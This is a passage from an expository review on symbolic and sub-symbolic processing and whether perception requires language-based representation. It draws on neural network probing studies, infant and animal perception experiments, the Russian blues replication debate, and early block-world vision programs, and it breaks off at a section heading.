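# Symbolic and sub-symbolic processing in AI: can perception do without language-based representation?

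## What do symbolic, sub-symbolic and language-based mean?

Symbolic and sub-symbolic processing are two ways in which a machine or a mind might represent the world and use those representations. A symbolic system applies rules to structures made of symbols, as a person does when solving an equation by rearranging letters and numerals on paper. A sub-symbolic system does arithmetic on large sets of numbers, most of which don't correspond to anything we have a word for. Early artificial intelligence relied mainly on symbolic programs. The systems that now recognise faces, caption photographs and hold conversations are neural networks, which are sub-symbolic, at least on the surface.

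Perception is hard to classify in these terms. An eye or a camera registers only varying amounts of light, but people can usually put what they see into a sentence, which is a structure of symbols, so seeing itself may seem to involve something like a sentence. The information changes form somewhere between the light and the sentence. Researchers disagree about how early this happens and whether a system could see without it. A cup standing to the left of a book will serve as an example to distinguish the terms.

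### Symbols and rules

The classic definition of a symbolic system comes from *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, a lecture published in 1976 by Newell and Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence. They called it a physical symbol system. Its symbols are physical patterns, and its expressions are several symbols in some physical relation, such as one next to another. It also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions, so its collection of expressions keeps changing as it runs. A general-purpose computer comes very close to this description.

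Two further notions, designation and interpretation, connect the patterns to objects and processes. An expression designates an object if the system, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. An expression can also designate a process, and the system interprets such an expression by carrying out the process.

A symbol is a discrete token that stands for something and combines with other tokens under rules that depend only on its form. A symbolic system might represent the scene on the table as LEFT-OF(cup, book), and a rule could let it write RIGHT-OF(y, x) wherever it finds LEFT-OF(x, y). To apply the rule, the system only has to match the shapes of the tokens and copy them into new places. It would work just as well if the tokens were Q17 and Z4, since nothing about the mark "cup" resembles a cup.

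Newell and Simon based the physical symbol system hypothesis on this definition. It states that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything that shows general intelligence will prove, on analysis, to be a symbol system, and "sufficient" means that any symbol system of enough size can be organised further to show general intelligence. They presented the hypothesis as an empirical generalisation, like the germ theory of disease, to be tested against the facts. Their evidence was the record of programs that played chess, solved puzzles, interpreted scenes and modelled how people solve problems. They also counted the absence of any specific rival hypothesis in their favour. Neural networks now provide such a rival, with many working examples, so this argument no longer holds.

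Newell and Simon's hypothesis is about whole intelligent systems, so it bears on perception only indirectly. A creature could satisfy it by reasoning and planning with symbols, even if its eyes and the first stages of its visual processing worked in some other way.

### Numbers below the level of concepts

A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which holds a number called its activation. Connections run between the units, and each connection has a weight, a number that fixes how strongly one unit influences another. To find its new value, a unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, and squeezes the total into a limited range. In symbols, with *a* for activations and *W* for weights:

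*a*ₖ = σ(Σⱼ *W*ₖⱼ *a*ⱼ), where a common choice for σ is σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If a unit receives activations of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 through weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, the sum is 1.85 and the squeezed result is about 0.86. Training makes many small changes to the weights, which together serve the role of a program in an ordinary computer. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, note that this basic idea has not changed since the field began, though the largest networks now have trillions of weights.

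*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes two ways to represent things with units. The most straightforward is local, or localist, coding, in which each thing has its own unit, such as one for cups and one for books. In distributed coding, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Ten on-off units can code ten things locally, but they have 1,024 possible patterns.

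In their example of the difference, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If the coding is distributed, learning changes the connections from every unit active in the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern shares many of those units, so the network's estimate for gorillas shifts too, without any extra rule. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections fall on the part of the pattern common to all apes, and the liking stays attached to the part peculiar to chimpanzees. With one unit per species, changing the chimpanzee unit doesn't affect the gorilla unit, so the designer has to add a separate process to generalize from one species to another.

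Distributed coding has disadvantages. A single unit for cups is easy to link to a name, and a person inspecting the network can see at once what is active. Both are harder when a pattern over many units represents cups. Two patterns over the same units also interfere with each other, so a network that must represent a cup and a book together needs some way to keep them separate. Hinton and colleagues suggested using a separate group of units for each role in a relation, such as one group for the thing that likes and another for the thing liked.

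Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, based his account of the "subsymbolic" on distributed coding (connectionism is an older name for the study of neural networks). He distinguished two kinds of human performance. A novice who follows written instructions step by step uses what Smolensky called the conscious rule interpreter. The rules are in words, and different people can follow them and get the same result. He assigned almost everything else to an "intuitive processor", including perception, practised movement, fluent speech and all animal behaviour. He hypothesised that the state of the intuitive processor is a list of numbers, one per unit, and that its knowledge lies in the weights. On this hypothesis, a concept such as *cup* is a pattern over many units, and the units code finer features than the concepts people consciously use to describe the task. Smolensky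 therefore rejected cognitive science's traditional assumption that intuition also consists of following rules about cups, books and the like, only unconsciously.

From this he drew his most ambitious claim, that the intuitive processor can generally be described completely, formally and precisely only at the lower level, the level of units. Descriptions in terms of everyday concepts would be incomplete, informal or approximate.

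One of Smolensky's models makes the claim easier to grasp. It is a small network that answers questions about an electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a certain resistance goes up. Some units represent changes in current, voltage and resistance, and others represent small combinations of changes that physics allows. No unit contains Ohm's law. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network always reaches the answer that the law requires, so an observer could fairly describe it as following the law. Given contradictory information, it settles on a state that satisfies as many of the constraints as possible, and Ohm's law no longer predicts the result. The equations for the units describe the network's behaviour in both cases. Smolensky compared this to physics, where quantum mechanics explains both why Newton's laws describe large objects so well and where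 those laws fail. However, he had built the network's expertise in by hand, so the model illustrates his claim without testing it.

Smolensky explained in *Subsymbolic Computation Theory for the Human Intuitive Processor* (2012) that he chose "subsymbolic" over "nonsymbolic" because he expected symbolic descriptions to be good approximations of what intuition computes, though not of how it computes it. Griffiths and colleagues defend a similar division today, using symbolic systems to characterise the problems that minds have to solve and neural networks to explain how minds approximately solve them.

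In his 1988 paper, Smolensky defined sub-symbolic processing and wrote that the intuitive processor is "presumably" responsible for perception. He said that he was formulating hypotheses and would not argue for their scientific merit, so whether seeing fits his definition needs separate evidence.

### One scene in three forms

The formula LEFT-OF(cup, book) makes explicit that the cup is to the left of the book. Swapping the two names gives a different formula, which describes a different scene. A rule can convert the original formula to RIGHT-OF(book, cup), or combine it with LEFT-OF(book, lamp) to produce LEFT-OF(cup, lamp). The formula omits the colour of the cup, the width of the gap, the direction of the handle and the light on the table. It also doesn't show that someone or something first had to decide that the scene contained exactly one cup and one book, and from whose side of the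 table to judge "left".

A grid of pixel values is close to the opposite. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, used a version small enough to print. Their "images" are rows of ten pixels, with 0 for background and a whole number for each kind of object. If 3 means cup and 8 means book, the scene is

0 0 3 0 0 0 8 0 0 0

and anyone can see which comes first. The toy flatters the format, though, because the 3 is already a label for cups, a symbol in all but name. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel, there are 150,528 numbers and none of them means cup. Such a grid is iconic, or picture-like: parts of it stand for parts of the scene. The brightness at any point is there to be read, and so is the distance between any two points. What cannot be read off is that there are objects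 at all. If someone dims the lamp, nearly every number changes, while the formula stays exactly as it was.

An embedding is the list of numbers, often several hundred long, that a network uses to represent an input. The list acts as coordinates in a space where nearness means similarity. The photograph of the cup and the book will lie near other photographs of cups and books, and perhaps not far from one of a mug beside a magazine. Some networks learn from captioned images to put pictures and captions into one shared space; CLIP is the best known. A computer can then score how well a picture and a caption match by multiplying their lists number by number and adding the results. Embeddings therefore make similarity easy to measure, but the individual numbers need not mean anything to a person, and it can be hard to tell from them how the objects are arranged.

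If a network represents a scene by adding the embeddings of its parts, it loses their arrangement. Suppose the embedding of *cup* is [2, 1], that of *left of* is [0, 3] and that of *book* is [5, 0]. The sum for a cup to the left of a book is [7, 4], and so is the sum for a book to the left of a cup. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* with "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". To distinguish the two, a network must do something other than add, as the toy network of Yamamoto and colleagues did. After training on enough different kinds of object, it matched rows to the right captions even for pairs of objects that had not appeared together in training.

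Researchers use a simple test called a probe to find out what a trained network's embedding contains. The probe is most often a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers and outputs "left" or "right" depending on whether the sum passes a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on some examples and test the classifier on others.

In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) ran such a test on ten CLIP-type networks. They used a collection of photographs from *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023), in which the objects stay the same and only their spatial relation varies. When the networks had to match a caption to either a photograph or its mirror image, all ten performed at chance, scoring between 0.47 and 0.51 after correction for a general bias towards unflipped photographs. But a linear probe on the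 same embeddings recovered which object was on the left in 65 to 94 per cent of cases. The researchers then isolated the part of each embedding that reverses when the picture does, by taking half the difference between the embedding of a photograph and that of its mirror image. On this part alone the probe reached 77 to 99 per cent. The embeddings therefore contained the information, but the ordinary comparison with a caption did not recover it, and a search through a million captions left nine of the ten networks near chance.

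In other pictures, the information really was lost. A network of this type first computes a list of numbers for each small patch of the image, then pools the lists into one embedding. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou pasted pairs of objects onto a plain background so that only their arrangement varied. The final embedding showed almost perfectly whether the two objects were side by side or one above the other. But in nine of the ten networks, no probe could identify which object was on which side much better than chance, though the patch-by-patch numbers still contained that information. So when a network fails to report something, the information may be lost, or it may be present in a form the reporting mechanism cannot use. Probes can partly distinguish the two cases. A successful probe shows that the information is available to that kind of probe, but not whether the network itself ever uses it.

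### Words, tokens and simulations

Symbols need not be words, and assuming that they are is the most common mistake people make with these terms. Newell and Simon stated explicitly that their use of "symbol" was "not restricted to human symbol systems". A pattern of voltages that stands for a cup and is used in rules is a symbol, whether or not the machine can process English. "Language-based" can therefore refer either to a public language that speakers share, such as English or Japanese, or to a language-like format inside a single mind or machine. Such a format has discrete parts that keep their identity when they are recombined. For example, the token for the cup is the same in LEFT-OF(cup, book) and LEFT-OF(book, cup).

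Distributed patterns do not generally behave like that. Smolensky took up a suggestion by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn that one might find a network's representation of coffee by subtracting its pattern for a cup without coffee from its pattern for a cup with coffee. What remains represents coffee as it is in a cup, with features such as hot liquid and a burnt odour, but also brown liquid with curved sides and brown liquid touching porcelain. The same subtraction with a can, or with a man who has drunk some coffee, gives a different pattern. These patterns have a family resemblance, which is often enough for the network to treat them alike, but no single part appears unchanged in all of them.

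Text raises the reverse problem, because words can enter a machine without being processed as symbols. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with an identifying number in a fixed vocabulary. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) describes such models as operating exclusively on these identifiers. This is accurate for the input, but the model uses each identifier only to look up a row in a table. That row is a list of numbers called an embedding, and from there on the model does arithmetic on such lists. A rule that matches shapes treats "cup" and "mug" only as two different tokens, but their embeddings can be close together, so what the model learns about one affects what it does with the other.

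For this reason, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) classes language models as purely connectionist and contrasts them with SOAR, a 1980s program that explicitly stores and manipulates symbols. A language model takes in and produces discrete tokens, but its processing in between is sub-symbolic, so it is not a symbolic system in the classical sense. Training may still produce something like symbolic structure inside it. McCoy and colleagues closely approximated the internal states of several language models with combinations of symbols and positions, which is the kind of approximate higher-level order that Smolensky expected.

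One remaining objection is that all these networks run on digital computers, which are themselves symbol systems. Smolensky, in *Cognition* (2012), replied that the symbols in a program simulating a network refer to such things as "the fifth activation value", not to cream or coffee. A symbolic theory of mind needs symbols that stand for the things being thought about, and the simulation has none among its basic elements. Explaining why a network took the picture for a cup on the left requires activations and weights, whether the sums were done by computer or with pencil and paper. Conversely, if someone compiled a rule-based program into a network, and the rules still gave an exact and complete account of everything it did, the network would merely implement a symbolic system. Smolensky conceded that if all valid network models of the mind turned out like this, his own programme would have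 failed.

### Four claims in one question

With these terms in hand, the question whether perception can do without language-based representation comes apart into four. A person who answers "no" might be asserting any of the following:

1. A perceiver must itself have a public language.
2. A system can learn to see only with linguistic supervision, that is, with labels, captions or other words attached to what it sees.
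3. The inner format of perception must be language-like.
4. Language by itself can supply perceptual knowledge, such as knowledge of which colours look alike.

Writers easily confuse these four claims, though each could be true while the other three were false. The hypothetical cases that follow show that the claims are logically separate. They are not evidence of how people or machines actually see.

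A philosopher might hold that perceiving a cup *as* a cup requires the concept of a cup, and that only speakers of a shared language have concepts. On this view, a perceiver needs a public language. The philosopher can still accept that the visual system tunes itself by exposure to light, with no words attached to any image, that its inner states are like pictures, and that reading could never tell a person blind from birth how red looks.

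Or suppose the only way to get a network to see was to train it on captioned photographs. After training, engineers remove the part that handled the captions. The remaining network takes in pixels and outputs embeddings. It cannot understand or produce words, so it has no public language, even though its training required one. Its embeddings need not have discrete, recombinable parts, and it might have learned nothing about how things look from the captions alone.

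An animal could be born with a visual system that builds inner expressions such as LEFT-OF(cup, book). These expressions would have a language-like format even if the animal had never heard a word and would learn nothing from hearing one. Griffiths and colleagues note that some researchers have proposed an inner "language of thought" even for vision, which many people regard as better suited to neural networks.

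Finally, written text might contain enough remarks about colours and shapes for a reader without sight to work out which things look alike. Language alone would then supply a good deal of perceptual knowledge, though animals without language learn the same facts by looking, without instruction and in a picture-like format.

The claims also call for different kinds of evidence. A single animal that sees without speech is enough to refute the claim that perception requires public language, and a single network that learns to see from images alone would refute the claim that it requires supervision. The natural test of whether language alone can supply perceptual knowledge is a system trained only on text. The answer may well differ between knowing that orange is nearer to red than to blue and recognising an orange cup.

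Of the four claims, only the one about format depends directly on the contrast between symbolic and sub-symbolic processing. This contrast is separate from whether a system has learned from language, since a network trained on millions of captions can be entirely sub-symbolic and a creature that has never encountered a word can use many symbols. The format claim is also the hardest to test, because researchers cannot observe a format directly and have to infer it from behaviour and from probes. A probe that recovers "left" from an embedding does not establish that the embedding has a separate part meaning LEFT-OF. Even a firm finding that human vision has a language-like format would not establish that perception *must* have one, as the claim states.

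## Do people and animals perceive without language?

The claim that a perceiver must have a public language is the easiest of the four to test, because it can be tested on pigeons, on babies who have not yet learned to speak, and on adults who have lost most of their language after brain damage. Since even a light meter responds to light, these cases count against the claim only if the subjects perceive something that the pattern of light does not simply contain, such as a whole object when only parts of it are visible, or a kind of thing that looks different in every picture.

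### Whole objects at four months

When a book hides the middle of a cup, adults still see one cup. In *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, Kellman and Spelke (1983) asked whether four-month-old infants do something similar. Infants can't answer questions, so the researchers measured how long the infants looked at displays. Infants look less and less at a display they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation, and usually look longer again when something seems new.

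In the first experiment, 16 infants watched a black rod slide from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. Once their looking time had fallen by half, the experimenters removed the block and alternately showed a complete rod and a rod with a gap where the block had been. Infants tend to look longer at what is new to them, so they should look longer at the broken rod if they had perceived a single rod behind the block, and at the complete rod if they had perceived two pieces. On first seeing the broken rod, they looked 32.2 seconds longer than at the end of habituation, compared with 0.6 seconds longer for the complete rod. This difference came mainly from the first pair of test trials. Another 16 infants first watched a rod whose top moved behind the block while its bottom stayed still. They then looked about 8 seconds longer at both test rods, so infants do not simply prefer broken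 rods.

The result depended on movement. In a second experiment, the rod stood still behind the block, its two ends aligned and the same colour. Adults see one rod in such a display, but the infants' looking time rose about equally for the complete rod (3.5 seconds) and the broken one (4.6 seconds). Infants who had first seen either rod in full view looked longer at the other, so they could tell the two apart. In a third experiment, the gap in the broken rod was larger than the block, so parts of the rod that had been visible were now missing. The infants looked longer at this broken rod. Kellman and Spelke concluded that infants see a stationary rod as continuing behind the block, but in no definite way, much as adults have no definite impression of what lies behind their heads.

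Four-month-olds have heard plenty of speech, but this is unlikely to explain why they saw the moving rod as whole and not the stationary one. Adults describe both as one rod, so an infant who had learned the idea from them would have no reason to treat the two differently. Kellman and Spelke suggested instead that infants may have an inherent conception of an object as something connected that moves as a unit. That is a bold conclusion to draw from a few looking times, but even if it is wrong, the infants perceived more than the visible surfaces, and they did so without words.

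### Colours and photographs

Skelton and colleagues (2017) used looking times to test whether infants divide colours into categories before they learn colour words. According to *Infants look longer at colours that adults like when colours are highly saturated*, a later reanalysis of their data, infants aged four to six months saw one hue over eight trials and then a new one, with separate groups for 13 pairs of hues. If the infants looked longer at the new hue, they had treated it as different from the old one. Science News' *Babies categorize colors the same way adults do* reports that the 179 babies divided the hues into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. These divisions corresponded to ones common in the vocabularies of 110 languages of non-industrialised societies.

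If infants everywhere are born with these categories, the words for them came later and only labelled them. Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, doubted that the categories are innate, since even the youngest infants in such studies have had several months of exposure to their culture. They tested rhesus macaques, whose colour vision is almost identical to that of humans. Four monkeys completed 209,456 trials. On each trial, a monkey saw a coloured disc, waited just under a second, and then chose among four discs by looking at one. It was rewarded only if it chose the disc that matched the first exactly.

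If a monkey has a colour category centred on some green, it should mistake a colour at the edge of the category for one nearer the centre more often than the other way round. Garside and colleagues found that uneven spacing between the test colours explained the monkeys' errors better than the two shared categories, a peach and a teal, that had appeared at first. On the standard scale from which they had drawn the 64 colours, neighbouring teals seem to look more alike than neighbouring colours elsewhere, which produces errors in both directions. Once the researchers allowed for this, no shared category remained in the monkeys' data, but the same analysis of human data still pointed to shared categories.

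One monkey had its own colour category, for pea green. Garside and colleagues concluded that an animal can form a colour category without language, but that a community probably needs language, or something like it, to agree on shared categories. The evidence for private categories comes mainly from this monkey, the only one with a small lesion in its visual cortex, though the others showed weaker trends of the same kind. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, however, states that several animals treat colour categorically. An earlier macaque study reached the same conclusion, but according to Garside and colleagues, its design made comparisons across category boundaries easier than comparisons within them.

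The infant and monkey results seem to conflict, but the tasks differ enough that they could both be right. Resolving this matters much more for explaining the origin of colour words than for deciding whether seeing colour requires them. On the easiest trials the monkeys failed only 6 to 14 per cent of the time, and they mostly confused similar colours. They could therefore see colours and tell which were more alike, even if they had no shared categories.

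Pigeons can also learn a category that has no single colour or outline. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, a review of what language does to perception and thought, Xie and Alanwar (2026) report that pigeons trained on photographs learn to pick out those that contain a person, even among photographs they have not seen before. Success on new photographs means that they had not just memorised the old ones, but it doesn't show which features they use. A pigeon might combine several cues, such as patches of skin colour and the shapes of heads, without knowing anything else about people.

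Some animals have something like words. Xie and Alanwar mention that elephants and dolphins address individuals with particular calls, and so do marmosets. This complicates another of their examples, in which single neurons in a marmoset's hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, responded to both the face and the voice of the same individual. Marmosets link sight and sound without human language, but they may have something like names. This doubt hardly applies to the example of pigeons and photographs of people. Still, no species other than humans has anything close to a vocabulary of tens of thousands of items that combine by rule.

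A philosopher who holds that only speakers have concepts can accept all of these results. On that view, the infant tracks a moving surface and the pigeon discriminates between pictures, but neither perceives a rod *as* a rod or a person *as* a person. No experiment on animals could count against the view if "perceive as" means applying a concept from a shared language, but then we learn little about seeing from it. The experiments do count against it if "perceive as" means treating varied things as alike, or separate surfaces as one object.

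### Adults who lose language

Infants and animals show that perception can begin without language, but adults might come to depend on language to perceive after years of using it. Studying people with aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage, is the natural way to test this.

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) reviewed this evidence and argued that language is a tool for communication rather than for thought. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, people with severe aphasia after left-hemisphere damage can still solve arithmetic and algebra problems and reason about what other people are thinking. Three men with large lesions around the brain's main language areas had severe difficulty with grammar, but their procedures for calculation were intact. Brain imaging of healthy people also supports this view, since understanding computer code engages the language network weakly or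 not at all.

These results bear on the question only indirectly, because they concern reasoning more than perception. Still, if people can do algebra after losing language, it would be odd if they could not recognise a cup. The patients also all grew up with language, and their brains may have kept something they gained from it. The infant experiments don't have this problem. Infants may perceive in some primitive way that adults have left behind, but the aphasia cases involve adults, so the two kinds of evidence are stronger together.

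Some abilities seem to need words at the moment of use. In one experiment that Xie and Alanwar describe, adults who were repeating speech aloud could not combine the shape of a room with the colour of a wall to work out which way they were facing. They behaved like rats and young children. Clapping a rhythm did not have this effect. The result suggests that language helps people combine two pieces of information, but it doesn't suggest that they stopped seeing the wall or its colour.

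### Two Russian blues

Even if seeing does not require language, a language might change what its speakers see. The best-known recent test of this concerns the colour blue. Russian has no single everyday word for blue, so speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) compared 26 native Russian speakers with 24 native English speakers.

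Each participant saw three blue squares, one above and two below, and pressed a key to show which of the lower two was identical to the upper one. The colour of the non-matching square sometimes had a different Russian name from the colour of the other two, and sometimes the same name. Earlier studies had asked people to remember colours or judge how similar they looked, and critics replied that participants might just have used the names to help them remember or to break ties. In this experiment, the squares stayed on the screen until the participant answered, and every trial had one correct answer.

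Participants did the task in three ways: on its own, while silently rehearsing an eight-digit number, and while remembering a pattern of four black squares in a grid. The researchers had checked beforehand that the two were equally hard to remember. At the end, participants sorted the blues by name so that the researchers could use each person's own boundary between the two categories. English speakers sorted them into "light blue" and "dark blue" and put the boundary in almost the same place. The mean reaction times for closely similar blues, in milliseconds, were as follows.

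| Second task | Russian speakers, across the boundary | Russian speakers, same side | English speakers, across the boundary | English speakers, same side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 | 1,288 | 900 | 914 |
| Remembering a grid | 1,162 | 1,270 | 911 | 922 |
| Rehearsing digits | 1,325 | 1,260 | 952 | 955 |

With no second task, Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster when the two blues had different names in Russian. English speakers showed no reliable difference, and neither group showed one when the blues were less similar.

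The digit condition separates two explanations. Years of speaking Russian might have made early vision more sensitive around the boundary, and that change would persist while a person rehearsed digits. Alternatively, the names might come to mind during the task and help to separate the colours, in which case occupying the verbal system should remove the advantage. Rehearsing digits did remove it, while remembering a grid did not. Winawer and colleagues concluded that language contributes while the person is deciding, but they could not determine whether the names feed back into early visual processing or only enter a later stage that combines the name with the colour.

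The Russian speakers were less accurate across the boundary than within a category when they had no second task (87 against 93 per cent), so they may have been faster partly because they were less careful. Winawer and colleagues ran two further analyses and found no sign that this explained the effect.

Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, repeated the matching task and did not find the advantage. They used 40 trials for each pair of colours, whereas Winawer and colleagues had used four. Reaction times did not depend on the boundary in their first experiment, with 17 Russian speakers and 18 controls at a Scottish university, or in a preregistered second experiment with 20 Russian speakers in Moscow. Russian speakers switched from one name to the other more sharply than the controls did, but the boundary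 moved when the researchers showed more light or more dark blues.

Martinovic and colleagues suspect that the original effect came from brightness. On a light background, two dark blues are harder to tell apart than two light ones separated by the same amount of luminance. Pairs within a category included the darkest blues, while pairs across the boundary lay in the middle of the range. The dark pairs could have raised the average response time within categories, especially for the Russian speakers, who were slower overall.

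This would explain the advantage in ordinary viewing, but it would not easily explain why the advantage disappeared when people rehearsed digits, since the dark pairs were just as dark then. Neither of the new experiments included the digit condition. They also differed from the original in several ways: the first left out five of its 20 colours, the original paper had not reported the background, and the new participants responded much faster. But the original digit result comes from only 21 Russian speakers, with about a dozen cross-boundary trials each in that condition. The digit control is the experiment's best feature and the reason Xie and Alanwar rely on it, but its result deserves little weight until someone repeats it with more trials.

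A related claim, that colour categories affect perception more strongly in the right visual field, has held up less well. The right visual field projects to the left side of the brain, which handles most language in most people. Gilbert and colleagues reported the effect in 2006, and Winawer and colleagues cited such findings in support of their own. According to Xie and Alanwar, ten later versions of these experiments, with 230 observers, found category effects in both visual fields and no difference between them. A separate visual-search study found no category effect in either field at the boundary between green and blue, and a direct replication of Gilbert and colleagues' task also failed to find the difference between fields. People may still distinguish colours faster across some boundaries, but the link to the left hemisphere was one of the main reasons for attributing this to language.

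### Describing a face

Describing a sight in words can also make it harder to recognise later, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. In the original experiments, which Schooler and Engstler-Schooler published in 1990, people watched a video of a bank robbery. Those who then described the robber were about 25 percentage points less likely to identify him in a line-up than those who had done an unrelated writing task.

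In *Registered replication report*, Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in many laboratories, each of which had registered its plan in advance. Participants watched a 44-second video and then spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and their capitals. They also did a crossword for 20 minutes and finally looked at eight faces, with the option of answering that the robber was not among them. The first protocol mistakenly put the crossword after the description, whereas the original experiment had put it before. One laboratory noticed, and the organisers added a second round in the intended order before anyone had analysed the results.

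The mistake was useful because it let researchers compare two orders of tasks. When participants described the robber straight after the video and then did the crossword, correct identifications fell by 4 percentage points across 31 laboratories. When they did the crossword first and described him just before the line-up, correct identifications fell by 16 percentage points across 22 laboratories. Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens of Science on Itself*, saw this as "unequivocal support" for the existence of the effect. The second round does show a substantial effect, though it is smaller than the original one.

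But people wrote their descriptions after the robber had left the screen, so writing them can't have changed how he looked during the video. It must have affected what people remembered or how they compared that memory with the line-up, and the influence of timing fits this. Verbal overshadowing is therefore good evidence that language affects how people recognize faces, but it gives none that language affects how they see them.

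### Labels and their critics

The psychologist Gary Lupyan has proposed that words might affect vision itself, an idea he calls the label-feedback hypothesis. In his account, a name activates what a person knows about how things with that name look, and this activity feeds back into the processing of whatever the person is looking at. Hearing "cup" would temporarily make the visual system more responsive to the features typical of cups. The effect should be strongest while the name is active and fade afterwards. If the Russian result holds, it fits this hypothesis well, because rehearsing digits would keep the colour names from becoming active.

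Xie and Alanwar describe two experiments that test the idea more directly. In one, researchers hid a picture from awareness by showing it to one eye while rapidly changing patterns appeared to the other. Hearing the name of the hidden object could bring it into awareness. In the other, people searched a display for an object, and saying its name aloud made them faster. As the name became a poorer match for the object, saying it began to slow them down instead, as one would expect if the name was preparing them for a typical example.

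Labels may have some influence even before a child can use them. Twelve-month-olds form categories more readily when someone names the examples, and three-month-olds do so when they hear a word but not when they hear a tone. But the infants who saw the moving rod as whole did so without labels.

Firestone and Scholl (2016) replied that many apparent effects of this kind lie in judgement or memory rather than in perception. Older experiments illustrate the distinction. People who saw two circles joined by a bar later drew it more like eyeglasses or more like a dumbbell, depending on its label. Witnesses to a filmed collision estimated higher speeds if the question contained the word "smashed", and a week later they remembered broken glass that had not been there. In both experiments, as in verbal overshadowing, people responded after the image was gone, so the words could have altered their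 memory or their answer.

Their objection has less force against the Russian blues experiment, where the colours stayed in view and people had nothing to remember. It still has some force, because Winawer and colleagues left open a late decision stage, and people could decide faster about two blues without seeing them any differently. The hidden pictures are probably the hardest case for the critics, because the picture is still in view when the name has its effect, so memory of something seen earlier can't explain it. It is still unclear whether the name strengthens the faint visual signal or makes people readier to act on it.

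### Learning to read

Literacy gives clearer evidence of lasting change. Learning to read creates an area of visual cortex that responds selectively to written words, and it slightly reduces the response to faces at the same site. It also sharpens early responses to horizontal features, and the changes extend into V1, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Xie and Alanwar report that most of these changes appear even in people who learn to read as adults. Writing is too recent for evolution to have prepared the brain for it, so reading must take over regions that already served vision.

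A similar effect occurs in hearing, earlier in life. At six months, infants can distinguish speech sounds that their language does not use, but by twelve months they have lost most of this ability. Japanese infants become worse at telling English "r" from "l" during the same months that American infants become better at it.

These changes are more permanent than label feedback predicts, but they don't show that a word's meaning alters how its object looks. Letters and speech sounds are themselves things we see and hear. The visual system adapts with practice, and a reader has spent thousands of hours distinguishing small marks. People who never learn to read can still see, although they lack the specialised area.

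The automatic habit of reading can also interfere with a visual task without changing how things look. In the Stroop effect, people take longer to name the colour of the ink when the ink spells the name of another colour. In the original experiment, participants needed 110 seconds for 100 such words and 63 seconds for 100 plain coloured squares. Children who can't yet read show little interference. The word "red" in green ink still looks green to a literate adult, who only has to hold back the answer "red".

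### What speechless perception leaves open

Studies of infants and monkeys show that perception does not depend on a public language, whether or not the finding about Russian speakers and shades of blue holds up. Language can bias what people do with what they see. It may also bias the seeing itself, but the best evidence for this is still disputed.

None of these experiments shows in what form a creature without language represents what it sees. An infant who takes the two ends of a moving rod to be one object might represent this with an expression such as SAME-OBJECT(top, bottom), with something closer to a picture in which the rod continues behind the block, or with a pattern of activity that has no separate parts. The infant's looking times would be the same in each case.

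## Why did rule-based programs struggle to see?

Unlike an infant's format, a program's format is known, because a programmer chose it. In the 1960s and 1970s, many computer vision researchers chose symbols. Their programs turned an image into a list of lines, corners and surfaces and then applied rules to the list. Broader success would have shown that a language-like format is enough for seeing, but the programs worked only on drawings of blocks.

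### Fitting blocks to a drawing

The line of work began with *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids* (Roberts, 1963), a doctoral thesis at MIT. Roberts wrote one program to reduce a photograph to a line drawing and another to interpret the drawing as an arrangement of solids. The second program had three models (a cube, a wedge and a hexagonal prism), which it could stretch, turn, move and join face to face.

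*How to See a Simple World* (Mackworth, 1975), a critical review of the field's first decade, describes how the program matched a drawing to its stored models. The program looked for a promising fragment of the drawing, such as a junction surrounded by three convex polygons, and searched for a model with the same arrangement of faces. It then paired corners in the drawing with corners of the model. Four pairs are enough to calculate how the model must have been stretched, turned and projected to produce those points. If the fit was good, the program removed that block from the drawing and started again on the rest; otherwise, it tried something else.

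Mackworth traced this procedure by hand and found that it fails on some simple scenes. When a wedge sits on top of a box, none of the models that the fragments suggest passes the test of fit, so the program finds nothing. The program also tried the cube before the wedge to avoid splitting cubes into pairs of wedges, but this order led it to cut a box out of some objects that contained none. By 1975 it was also clear that the simple line-following used to find the lines seldom produced the complete drawing that the matching needed.

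SEE, a 1968 program by Adolfo Guzman, also at MIT, used no stored models. It treated certain junctions of lines as evidence that neighbouring regions belonged to one body. It handled many complicated piles of blocks, but Guzman had to keep adding rules for exceptions. Mackworth attributes this problem to SEE drawing conclusions about solid bodies directly from patterns in the drawing, without first working out what each line depicted.

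Other researchers, influenced by Noam Chomsky's work on syntax, wrote grammars for pictures. The approach "eventually collapsed and died", in Mackworth's words, but it left behind a useful technique. Just as linguists learn about grammar from sentences that speakers reject, researchers can learn about pictures from drawings of impossible objects. David Huffman and Max Clowes both did this in 1971 and independently arrived at the same method, line labelling.

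### The dictionary of junctions

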